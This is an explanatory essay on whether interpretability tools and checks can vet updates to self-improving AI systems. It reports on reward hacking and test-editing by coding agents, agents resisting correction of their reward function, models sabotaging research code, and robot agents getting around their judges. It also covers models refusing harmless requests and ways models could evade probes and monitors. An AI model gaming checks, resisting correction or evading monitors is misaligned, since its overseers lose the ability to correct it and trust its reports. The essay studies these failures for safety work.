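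*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves general results about this choice for idealised agents that can rewrite themselves at every step. In one example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function, which scores how well things are going, with one that always returns 1. It then gets a perfect score whether or not it wins, so it has no reason to win at chess.

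They compare three value functions, which are formulas for estimating how good an action will be in the long run. Consider an update that replaces the agent's utility function u with u′, and its policy π (its rule for choosing actions) with π′. For a single update of this kind, the value functions amount to the following:

| Value function | Estimated value of the update | Attitude to self-modification | Main danger |
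|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_π Σ γᵏ u′(hₖ) | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving with its perfect score |
| Ignorant | E_π Σ γᵏ u(hₖ) | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | E_π′ Σ γᵏ u(hₖ) | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Here hₖ is everything that has happened by step k, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The subscript on E shows which policy the agent expects to follow.

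The hedonistic agent chooses update B. Utilities in this model lie between 0 and 1, so a function that always returns 1 gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99. The ignorant agent judges updates by its present utility function but doesn't foresee that the update will change its behaviour. If it expects its present policy to earn 8, it values both updates at 8 and might accept either.

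The realistic agent predicts what it would do after each update and judges the results by its present function, so it values A at 10 and B at 2. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under the original function. This holds because, at each step, adopting a policy that would act worse after some possible observation lowers the expected score under that function, so an optimal agent never adopts one.

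This theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows the effect of every modification. Later theoretical work dropped the first assumption and found that, in the worst case, self-modification can make a nearly optimal agent's performance decline exponentially over time.

The theorem is also limited to a utility function inside the agent. The chess program's utility function might be the reward that the chessboard software reports. A realistic agent would keep this utility function but could alter the chessboard software to report wins. Similarly, a coding agent that values the reported score could choose update B even if it judges updates by its present utility function. It would choose A only if it valued the score that the present checker would give its future work.

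The 2021 paper models this case directly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function in force at time t. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that instead maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where k is the present time, so the agent scores every predicted state with its current reward function. They trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

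Such an agent may have a reason to keep its present reward function even when that function is wrong. If engineers find that the checker accepts edited tests and try to fix it, an agent that foresees the effect of the fix would expect its later work to score worse by the unfixed checker, so it would have a reason to stop them. The 2021 paper's remedy designs the agent to plan as if its present function would guide all its future actions, so it gains nothing by protecting or changing that function.

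Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that should collect diamonds but whose initial reward function favours rocks. A person nearby will correct the function if the agent walks past. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its behaviour avoids the person and collects rocks, while one that ignores this effect walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But because the second agent doesn't protect its reward function, accidents can also corrupt the function more easily.

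Both designs also rely on assumptions that a coding company would struggle to meet. One is that the reward function doesn't directly affect the world. But tests can affect it, because programmers read them to learn what the code should do, and other software may depend on them. An agent could therefore edit tests for reasons unrelated to its own score.

### Which function does a real network consult?

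A trained network might not use a reward function when it acts. Reward shaped the coding agent's weights during training, but when the agent fixes a bug, it may just produce the actions that those weights make likely. The function that scores its updates is in the gate's code, where engineers can read it. They can also keep a copy of the current checker out of the agent's reach and use it to score every candidate, in which case A would score 10 and B would score 2. This requires no interpretability, but any loopholes in that checker would remain.

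The question does arise if a network chooses between updates itself, as a language model might when it reads two proposals and recommends one. How the network was trained can provide a clue. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard reinforcement learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning. Agents that learn by some versions of SARSA may naturally take future changes to their reward function into account, while agents that learn by Q-learning may ignore them. The causal diagrams in the 2021 paper can rule out a motive for tampering but can't establish that an agent has one.

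Engineers could test the model by varying the two scores separately. If the model chooses update B more often when they raise B's present score from 2 to 12, but not when they raise B's future score from 100 to 200, its choices depend on the present function. The engineers could also find where the model represents each score, edit the representations one at a time, and see which edit changes the choice. Bush and colleagues used the same approach to show that a Sokoban agent relies on the routes represented in its activations. A probe alone wouldn't be enough, because the model could represent both scores but use only one. Even a clear result from invented comparisons might not hold for a real update that would affect the model's own training.

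### Detecting hacks while a model writes

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) asked the simpler question of whether activations can show that a model is hacking its reward while it writes an answer. They used versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen with seven or eight billion weights. For each model, they trained one adapter (a small set of added weights) on ordinary instructions and answers, and another on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit the scoring method on harmless tasks.

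The monitor uses sparse autoencoders to turn the activations in the model's last four layers into features. For each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the features at a given token came from the hacking adapter. The monitor averages these estimates over all tokens and layers, and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor only on the clean and fully hacking adapters. They then tested it on new adapters whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples, and compared its alarms with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. They reported the results as F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of hacks the monitor catches.

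| Hacking examples in training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

Llama's lowest F1 score, 0.76, was on the 5% adapters, which are the closest match to the coding agent's update. That score could mean that the monitor missed 39% of the hacks but raised no false alarms, or that it caught every hack but 39% of its alarms were false. F1 alone doesn't show which of these errors a gate should expect.

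F1 also depends on how common hacks are. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes would score 0.92 if half the episodes were hacks. On the coding agent's 1,000 episodes, the same monitor would catch 45 of the 50 hacks, wrongly flag about 48 honest episodes, and score 0.63. The monitor would still be useful, because the reviewers could read about 93 transcripts instead of 1,000.

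When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the timing of the signal differed between them. In Llama, it was strong early in the reasoning and then faded. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late after training on data with 5% or 10% hacking examples, but was more even with larger shares. These patterns held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that checked only the start of the reasoning could therefore work on Llama but fail on Qwen.

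Asking for step-by-step reasoning also strengthened the signal in the Llama and Falcon adapters trained on data with 5% or 10% hacking examples, but the effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen. The signal stayed low in the clean adapters, so reasoning alone didn't seem to create the problem.

The monitor may have learned to detect something other than hacking. During its training, every token from the hacking adapter was labelled as hacking, even in an honest answer, so the monitor could have learned any trace that the hacking data left in the model, including the data's style. This may be acceptable for a gate that checks whether an update contains such training, because the average signal generally rose with the share of hacking examples, although it levelled off in Qwen. The uncertainty about what the monitor detects is a bigger problem for reviewers who want to know which of 1,000 episodes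 were dishonest.

The results also can't show that activations reveal hacks that can't be detected from outputs. GPT-4o judged the outputs, so any hack that the monitor caught but GPT-4o missed would count as a false alarm. To test this claim, researchers would need to plant the hacks themselves, so that they knew the right answers without relying on GPT-4o.

### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

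Engineers might prefer to know what the update taught the model to favour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate this by comparing a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They assume that the two versions are related by

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward, and β controls how strongly training discourages the model from changing. If an answer has become more likely, R must be higher for it than for answers that have become less likely.

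In the earlier invented example, the coding agent's update raises its rate of test-editing on some difficult tasks from 20% to 30.5%, and the logarithm of 30.5/20 is about 0.42. The rate of all other behaviour falls from 80% to 69.5%, and the logarithm of 69.5/80 is about −0.14. The reconstructed reward is about 0.56β higher for test-editing than for other behaviour, even if nobody intended to reward test-editing.

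Beigi and colleagues can't do this sum for every possible answer, so they train a separate network to estimate R. It sees one answer from the new model and four from the old one, and learns to give the new model's answer the highest score. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the network's last layer into features. Because the network's final step is a weighted sum, the reward also splits into parts:

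R ≈ c + Σ ωᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, ωᵢ is how much each unit of that activity adds to the reward, and c is a constant. A reviewer could see how much of an answer's score came from, say, its length. To find the features responsible for hacking, the researchers look for those whose contribution to the reward on known hacks is more than two standard deviations above their usual contribution.

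They tested the reconstruction with five known reward models. Its rankings of answers correlated with the true rankings at between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

In a test with overlong answers, the method found 22 hacking features, which fell into four groups based on GPT-4o's descriptions: needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In another test, with models that refused harmless requests, it found 19 features for refusals, hedging and appeals to safety. A score combining the hacking features ranked a random hacked answer above a random honest one 86% to 91% of the time. Simple rules did so 58% to 79% of the time, and the best result came from a length rule in the test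 with overlong answers.

Penalising these features in further training also helped repair the model. Its refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, on harmful ones. A repaired coding agent would need a similar check that it could still edit incorrect tests.

A gate could apply this method to the current model and the candidate, since it needs only their answers. But it examines the internals of the network that estimates the reward, not those of the model under review. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the reconstruction can't settle which function the model uses, or whether it uses one at all. The formula also doesn't exactly describe the training of the coding agent, which learns by imitating its successes, but the comparison could still show what the update made more likely.

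### How hacking spreads

Reviewers may also have to look beyond the behaviour that earned the reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight for territory. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were moving their units, so 50 messages earned as much as one supply centre.

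The model learned to send duplicate messages, an easy way to earn points, and also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. The two behaviors increased together during training, and a keyword search confirmed both. Yan and colleagues suggest that reward hacking had spread to a similar but unrewarded action. Their evidence is a correlation in a single environment, so the model might instead have become more repetitive in general.

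They found these habits by running the transcripts through a different model and labelling patterns in the text with a sparse autoencoder built for that model. The method can therefore work without access to the agent's own activations. It also distinguished a failed training run from a successful one at about the sixth training step, before their rewards diverged at the ninth. Most of the signal came from a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game, which the failing model hadn't learned to do.

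However, a plausible label can mislead a reviewer. In one of their studies, 32 people tried to tell early training samples from late ones, with and without hints based on the discovered features or on summaries by a language model. A hint about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while a hint about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points. Some samples for that hint contained no foreign language. Experts had rated many of the hints as helpful, so a gate's designers would need to test whether each label improves reviewers' decisions rather than rely on such ratings.

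Learning to hack rewards can also lead to much more serious misbehaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that a model which had learned to hack some of the company's real coding environments also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code. The researchers had first given the model information about ways to hack, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen unaided. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A gate that relied only on the candidate's answers to questions could miss this.

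Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable prevented much of the wider misalignment, even though the model still learned to hack. The same hacking during training can therefore have different effects depending on the instructions given with it. If the coding company found a test-editing feature in two candidates, it would still have to check each one for sabotage and deception.

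An agent may also try to learn about its scorer before it hacks anything. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed agents that have no reason to change what they learn about the intended reward function, but warned that such agents might still seek information about it in harmful ways, such as forcefully interrogating a user. A monitor trained only on completed hacks might miss an agent that is still investigating its scorer. Engineers also couldn't label all such investigation as hacking, because a coding agent often has good reasons to read the tests.

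### Updates written in plain language

Some systems store what they learn as text, which people can read without a probe. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) used language models whose weights never changed. After a few attempts at a task, the model reviewed the results and rewrote its own instructions. In one version of the experiment, it received only the visible reward. In another, it also received an unexplained warning whenever an action was dangerous.

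In one task, a model handled ten support tickets. Resolving a ticket earned 1 point on both a visible score and a hidden measure of the intended result. Closing a ticket without resolving it earned 3 visible points but lost 1 hidden point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both learned to resolve every ticket when they received danger warnings, but Gemini closed every ticket when it reviewed only its rewards.

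If the new instructions had included "close tickets without resolving them", a reviewer could have rejected the update immediately. Models often wrote instructions this clear in response to danger warnings. In the gridworld with the occasional supervisor, one model's instructions described high reward from the shortcut as a trap.

A harmful instruction can also look sensible. In a puzzle where the direct route permanently traps a box in a corner, a model that saw only rewards wrote "Never move away from the goal's direction." A reviewer would have to know about the box to recognise the danger. The text also doesn't fully determine the model's behaviour. Both models closed every ticket even with fixed, generic instructions and no updates, so a reviewer who read only those instructions would have found no sign of the hack.

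Gallego concludes that reviewing rewards alone makes models less safe, but the evidence is mixed. On the ticket task, Claude hacked less after reviewing its rewards than it did with fixed instructions. The main example of decline is a boat race in which Claude's hidden score fell from 20 to −10. Its visible score also fell, from 10 to −5, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. The models that saw only rewards were also told "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even dangerous ones, which may have affected what they wrote.

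The coding company could combine the two kinds of record by asking its agent to explain each update in words, but the agent might describe an update to its weights inaccurately. Gallego's instructions are more reliable evidence because they are the update itself, which the model reads before it acts.

### Hacks that nobody has labelled

A monitor trained on known hacks may miss new ones. Wilhelm and colleagues tested their monitor on new mixtures of training data, but all the hacking examples came from the same collection. Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 known hacks to identify the features responsible, and they acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unanticipated hacks. The features they found for overlong answers and for needless refusals were largely distinct, so a detector for one might not help much in finding the other.

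This could make a bad update look like a success. Suppose the coding agent edits tests in 40 of its dishonest episodes, and in the other ten it writes code that recognises the tested inputs. A monitor trained on test-editing catches 36 of the 40 and none of the ten, and the engineers remove those 36. Under the invented effects used earlier, the four remaining test-editing episodes raise the rate of test-editing by 1.6 percentage points, while the 950 honest ones lower it by 9.5. The rate therefore falls by 7.9 points, and the engineers may conclude that they have fixed the problem, even though the update still teaches the agent to write code that recognises the tested inputs.

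Different hacks might share an internal signal, such as a representation that an answer will pass the check without doing what the user wants. Hacking can spread into other misbehaviour, which gives some reason to look for a shared signal but doesn't establish that all hacks use the same representation. An agent could also hack by accident if it misunderstood the task, and then it might have no representation of cheating for a probe to detect.

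Engineers could measure this weakness by leaving one kind of hack out of the monitor's training. For the coding agent, they could train a monitor on edited tests and forged logs, then test it on code that recognises the tested inputs. They would repeat this for each kind of hack, and include legitimate edits to faulty tests to measure false alarms. If the monitor failed on the kinds left out of its training, they should treat it as a detector for specific tricks and rely on other checks for the rest, such as comparisons of the two models that need no labelled hacks, and tests the agent has never seen. Even a good result would apply only to a model that hadn't been trained against the monitor, since such training could teach it to evade detection.

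## Do interpretability readings stay valid after the system has changed itself?

Suppose the engineers build a probe to detect test-editing in the current coding agent, then use it to review the candidate. The probe reads activations, and the update has changed the network that produces them. A different score could mean that the agent behaves differently, or that the same behaviour is now represented differently. Even if the representation hasn't changed, choosing the best-scoring of many candidates tends to favour those the tools misjudge, and a system that understands the check can use that knowledge to get around it.

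### Persona vectors through a long training run

Persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that researchers use to measure or strengthen traits such as malice, can last a long time. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint they extracted a vector for each trait, added it to the activations as the model wrote, and had another model judge whether the answers showed more of the trait. Working vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They may form earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent sentences. Humour took much longer and had barely appeared by the end.

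The early vectors could also steer the finished chat model, after the rest of pretraining and three further stages of training, although later vectors generally had stronger effects. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. This is well above the near-zero similarity expected between two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions, but the early and final vectors still point in largely different directions. A second model, Apertus-8B, was an exception, because vectors for evil extracted before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

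These experiments tested whether the early vector could steer the model, and didn't measure how accurately it could detect the trait. Steering with it moves the activations partly in the right direction, which can be enough to change the answers. A reading taken with the same vector would combine the trait's signal with anything else that lies along the vector. The behaviour labelled "evil" also changed, with sadism becoming more common in the answers that the researchers used to compute the vector.

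### Probes on a model's successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models, which had only been pretrained. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model trained on text from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, started between 0.88 and 0.93, and the changes ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

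The probe's formula, w·h + b, helps explain this, because the score doesn't change when the activations h move at right angles to w. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds of equal size and the only change were a turn of θ, the probe would keep cos θ of their separation, or 87% for 30°. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than expected from the angles. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so a large angle seems to be normal after this kind of training, and engineers can't use it to tell whether a probe has failed.

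However, a gate has to approve or reject each update, so engineers must choose a threshold, and AUC doesn't measure how often the probes err at that threshold. With the default threshold, probes on the base models wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, and probes on the reasoning models wrongly flagged 38% to 68%.

The same thing could happen to the coding agent. Suppose the probe's scores average −2 for honest episodes and +2 for dishonest ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The probe would wrongly flag about 22 of 950 honest episodes and miss about one of 50 dishonest ones. If an update raised every score by 1, the probe would rank the episodes just as well, but it would wrongly flag about 151 honest ones. If the update instead lowered every score by 1, the probe would miss about eight dishonest ones.

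Tsatsos couldn't determine how well probes work after reinforcement learning, because the available models trained that way had hardly changed from their base versions. His probes also read requests, whereas the company wants to read what its agent is doing. Earlier research he reviews suggests that fine-tuning keeps most of a model's computations but can change the ones that safety training targets. An update that affects test-editing might likewise change the computation the probe reads.

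Some probes may last longer than others. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes "anchored" probes, which use an activation's similarity to the activations of reference inputs. Rotating every activation in the same way leaves those similarities unchanged. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on refusals without updating the probes, one version of the anchored probes held up better than standard ones.

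### Features that outlive their labels

A sparse autoencoder trained on one version of a model often works on the next. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test on Mistral-7B in which the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. In the same study, transfer worked poorly for a small Gemma model.

Averages like these can hide a loss in the part a gate relies on. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a base model's autoencoders with versions trained further on chats. Their overall scores were similar, but the chat-trained version reconstructed the direction associated with refusing requests to within about 11° (a cosine of 0.98), while the original was off by about 31° (0.86).

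A feature can also keep its label while its meaning changes. According to Tsatsos's summary, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that a base model's features remain relevant in the chat version but become active in different patterns. In the coding agent, a feature that was active only when the agent changed a test file might, after an update, be active when it changes any file. Engineers who trusted the old label would then think test-editing had increased when it had not. If the feature instead became active for only some test-file changes, they could miss a real increase.

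Galichin and colleagues recommend monitoring how existing features drift rather than looking for entirely new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this by running every checkpoint through the same frozen autoencoder and calculating

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(t) is the average activation of feature f at checkpoint t, and T is the last one. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out, a frozen autoencoder can't adapt to the update, so any change in its features reflects a change in the model. It also has no feature for something the original model never represented. That might appear only as a larger reconstruction error, so the engineers should track the error as well.

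Rechecking the labels may be manageable after a narrow update. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features, so engineers could recheck those first. Rechecking may be harder for a system that never stops training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that the directions of features keep shifting after the features acquire a meaning, and settle only late in training.

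### Checks that fail without warning

A robotics experiment shows how much damage a bad check can do when nobody retests it. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes for later tasks. In one simulated run, the agent wrote a verifier, a program that checked whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It calibrated the verifier on 16 attempts, including three failures, none of which involved any movement. It then saved the verifier's verdict as a fact, which every later session inherited. The verifier passed 699 later attempts, 91% of which had failed.

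That 91% is the share of the verifier's passes that were wrong, not the share of failures that it passed. The two can be very different when success is rare. If a robot succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and a verifier passes all 50 successes and a fifth of the 950 failures, then 190 of its 240 passes (79%) are wrong even though it caught 80% of the failures.

The verifier did harm because the agent stopped trying once an attempt passed its check, and 637 attempts ended this way without another grasp. The run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but no verifier scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Runs with identical setups often differed widely, so the verifier may not account for the whole gap. The verifier was flawed from the start, rather than becoming outdated, because the agent had calibrated it on too few kinds of failure. It was ordinary code, but a probe fitted to a handful of dishonest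 episodes could go wrong in the same way.

Gates can also fail in ways that are even harder to notice. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which describes a self-improving detector of faked medical images, reports a five-character bug in the program that scored proposed changes. The bug made every comparison a tie, so every proposal in a full batch of runs passed. The main evaluation used different code and kept producing normal scores. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a language model judged whether training data was diverse enough for a weight update. It did not follow half its instructions, but its operators had assumed it was working because it always returned a score.

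### Training against a tool

An interpretability tool is robust to training if a model trained to satisfy it really has the property the tool is meant to measure. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger gives the example of a tool that indicates a model cares about gold coins. If the tool is robust and engineers retrain the model with a penalty on that reading, the reading should disappear only if the model stops caring about gold coins.

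Experiments have found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour its designers wanted to remove, though this doesn't always happen.

The problem also occurs outside interpretability. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes PlayWorld, which trains a robot's controller inside a learned simulation. With prolonged training, the simulated reward could keep rising while success on the real robot fell, because the controller had adapted to the simulation's small mistakes.

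### Picking the best-looking candidate

Even if the coding company never trains against its probe, using the probe to choose between updates can put it under similar pressure. Suppose the agent proposes 100 updates, and the gate accepts the one with the lowest reading for test-editing. Each update has a 1% chance of replacing test-editing with a kind of cheating that the probe can't detect, which would give it an almost perfect reading. A gate that reviewed one update at random would encounter such an update 1% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 100 updates cheats this way is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the gate will then almost certainly accept one that does.

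Random measurement error has a milder effect. Suppose the candidates' true rates of test-editing average 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the readings have a standard deviation of 5 points, because 3² + 4² = 5². The lowest of 100 readings will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, at 7.5%. On average, only 9/25 of that 12.5-point advantage is real, so the true rate of the candidate the gate selects averages 15.5%. This is better than the 20% average for all candidates, but 8 points worse than the reading suggests.

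*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, argues that errors average out when a score is used only to sort candidates that were produced without access to it. This is reasonable for a large training set, where many examples survive the sorting, but errors can't average out when a gate accepts a single candidate. The survey also points out that one verifier can select training data, rank policies, supply rewards and approve actions, so a single error can affect all four. If the coding company used the same probe to filter episodes, choose a candidate and monitor the accepted agent, any cheating that the probe couldn't detect would get through at all three stages.

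The effect also builds up over successive updates. If each winner produces the next 100 proposals, those proposals may all inherit whatever made the probe's reading wrong. After many rounds, selection could have much the same result as training against the probe directly.

### A system that understands the check

A probe that catches 90% of dishonest episodes is useful if the other 10% slip through by chance. But an agent that could predict which kinds of cheating the probe misses could use only those. The probe would then catch none of the agent's cheating, even though it would still catch 90% of the dishonest episodes in the old labelled data. The engineers would therefore have to ask whether any way of cheating gets past the probe, which is a worst-case question rather than an average-case one.

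Hubinger expects a model like this to be a harder adversary than gradient descent, which makes small, local changes that researchers might learn to follow. A deceptive model might reason at least as well as a person, and it could avoid detection by changing what it thinks about, without knowing how its weights encode its thoughts. He compares this to beating a lie detector, and guesses that people could learn to fool any detector that present neuroscience could build, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. But researchers can examine a network's neurons far more completely than a person's. Gradient descent also has some advantages over the model, including direct access to the weights and more computing power than the model uses when it runs.

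Engineers also couldn't easily keep their tools secret, since a language model's internet training data probably includes text about interpretability. A self-updating system could learn more from the gate's decisions, because each one gives it some information about what passes. If a tool works only on models that aren't hiding anything, engineers have to know whether a model is hiding something before they can trust the tool.

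Agents already find ways around checks without showing any sign of a long-term plan. Wang and colleagues kept their final tests in a separate judge that the robot agents couldn't access, but some agents still got around this, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is the easiest reading to take because it requires no access to activations. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Such a decline could mean that a model is concealing something, or only that it does more of its work without writing it down. Either way, engineers who approved one version by reading its reasoning can't assume that the same method will work on the next.

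Hubinger suggests looking for something a model would need before it could deceive anyone, such as the ability to plan far ahead. Engineers could then reject an update before deception develops. This works only if deception requires whatever they look for. It could also lead them to reject useful updates, since a coding agent that handles long projects may need to plan far ahead.

### Recalibrating after each update

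If an update changes how the system represents a concept, engineers can refit the probe. Part of this needs no new labelling, because the existing labels describe the transcripts and not the old system's activations. Engineers can run the updated system over the old transcripts, record its activations and refit the probe to them. But its activations may differ when it writes its own episodes, and the old transcripts contain no examples of new behaviour. To cover these cases, people have to read and label new episodes after every update.

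Luo and colleagues recommend a procedure for learned judges in robotics that would also suit a probe. Engineers freeze the judge during an update, test it on current outcomes, refresh it if behaviour has shifted, and use the new version to relabel the stored data. In one study that Luo and colleagues review, refitting the judge between rounds raised a robot arm's success rates on two tasks by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with leaving it fixed. They also warn that refreshing a judge on examples it selected itself can reproduce its blind spots, and that refreshing it only on recent failures can make it lose distinctions that older behaviour requires.

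Refitting probes can also make their scores hard to compare between versions. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes that the researchers kept refitting during training turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction. After a turn that large, the engineers would need to confirm that the new probe still measures the same property before interpreting a change in its score.

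A simple check can catch some broken acceptance tests. The MedForge-RSI team distrusts a round's test if the system without the proposed change reproduces less than 70% of the predictions the team knows to be correct. This check is easy to run, but it can't find errors in cases where nobody knows the right answer.

### Keeping a tool in reserve

Engineers can protect a tool from selection by leaving it out of both training and the choice between candidates, and applying it only to the chosen candidate. In the example with random errors, a second, equally accurate probe with independent errors would give the chosen candidate an average reading of 15.5%, showing that the first probe's 7.5% was too low.

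Keeping the second probe out of the selection makes the company's choice slightly worse. If it had averaged the two probes and picked the lowest of the 100 results, the winner's true rate would have averaged about 14.5%. The protection also weakens if the engineers reject the winner and go down the list until a candidate passes the second probe, because that probe is then part of the selection. The second probe's errors may not be independent of the first's either, since two probes trained on the same labelled episodes will probably miss some of the same things.

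Luo and colleagues want the reserve to include evidence that an update can't rewrite, such as physical trials, protected raw measurements and human review. The coding company's equivalent would be tests that the agent has never seen and can't change, though these would miss any failure they don't cover.

### Limiting the size of each change

If each update changes the model only a little, the tools that worked on the previous version should mostly work on the new one. But the system would improve more slowly, and a small change isn't necessarily a safe one. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) limits how far fine-tuning may move a model's behaviour from that of the original. It argues that updates within the same limit can have qualitatively different results depending on their direction. An update that made the coding agent edit tests only when nobody was likely to look might fall well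 within such a limit.

Small changes also accumulate. If a rule allowed each update to turn the probe's direction by 5°, 18 updates turning it the same way would leave it at a right angle to where it started. The engineers could prevent this by measuring every change from one fixed reference model instead of from the latest version, as *Drift-Constrained Optimization* does. But the system would eventually reach the limit, and the engineers would have to stop the updates or choose a new reference model and validate their tools on it.

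A company could also limit changes to particular features. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to measure how far each feature has drifted from its value in the original model, and limits that drift during training so that the model keeps what it learned earlier. The company could try to protect safety-related features in the same way. But because the autoencoder's readings would then be part of training, the model might learn to keep them steady while its behaviour changed in ways the readings didn't capture.

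Relying on small updates also requires a trustworthy first version. If that version has already learned how the check works and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, a small update will probably leave that behaviour in place.

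## Can any check guarantee that every accepted update is safe?

A check that rejects every update will never accept an unsafe one. The guarantee is difficult only if the check must also accept enough safe updates for the system to improve. Much of the mathematics of self-improving systems concerns this trade-off, and two preprints from 2026 claim to prove that certain classes of checks can't meet both requirements. How much interpretability could help depends on what those proofs assume.

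### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set the strictest standard. His theoretical machine starts with one program that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. The searcher reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. Before the machine adopts a rewrite, the searcher has to prove that

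u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The left-hand side accounts for everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites. The right-hand side accounts for every alternative the searcher might find later, so if the axioms are consistent, an accepted rewrite is better than waiting for any of them. Some of these proofs could be short. For example, to justify doubling a subroutine's speed, the searcher only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either.

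A coding agent built this way would need axioms about its customers' projects and about what counts as a repair. If its utility function counted passed tests, the agent might well prove that editing the tests was useful. The proof guarantees improvement only as the utility function defines it. The agent also has to reject any change it can't prove is an improvement, and Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

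Paul Christiano doubts that self-modification needs special certainty. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from his blog, he questions the priorities of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was studying how an agent could rewrite itself and keep the same goal. He argues that an agent which shares our values and estimates things as well as people do would judge a proposed successor as well as it judges anything else. He adds that engineers could get fairly high confidence from ordinary testing, and older versions could monitor newer ones. He expects engineers to approve "tens" of changes rather than billions, because ten improvements of 30% each would make a system nearly 14 times as efficient (1.3¹⁰), and by then it should be good enough at design to make the earlier work obsolete.

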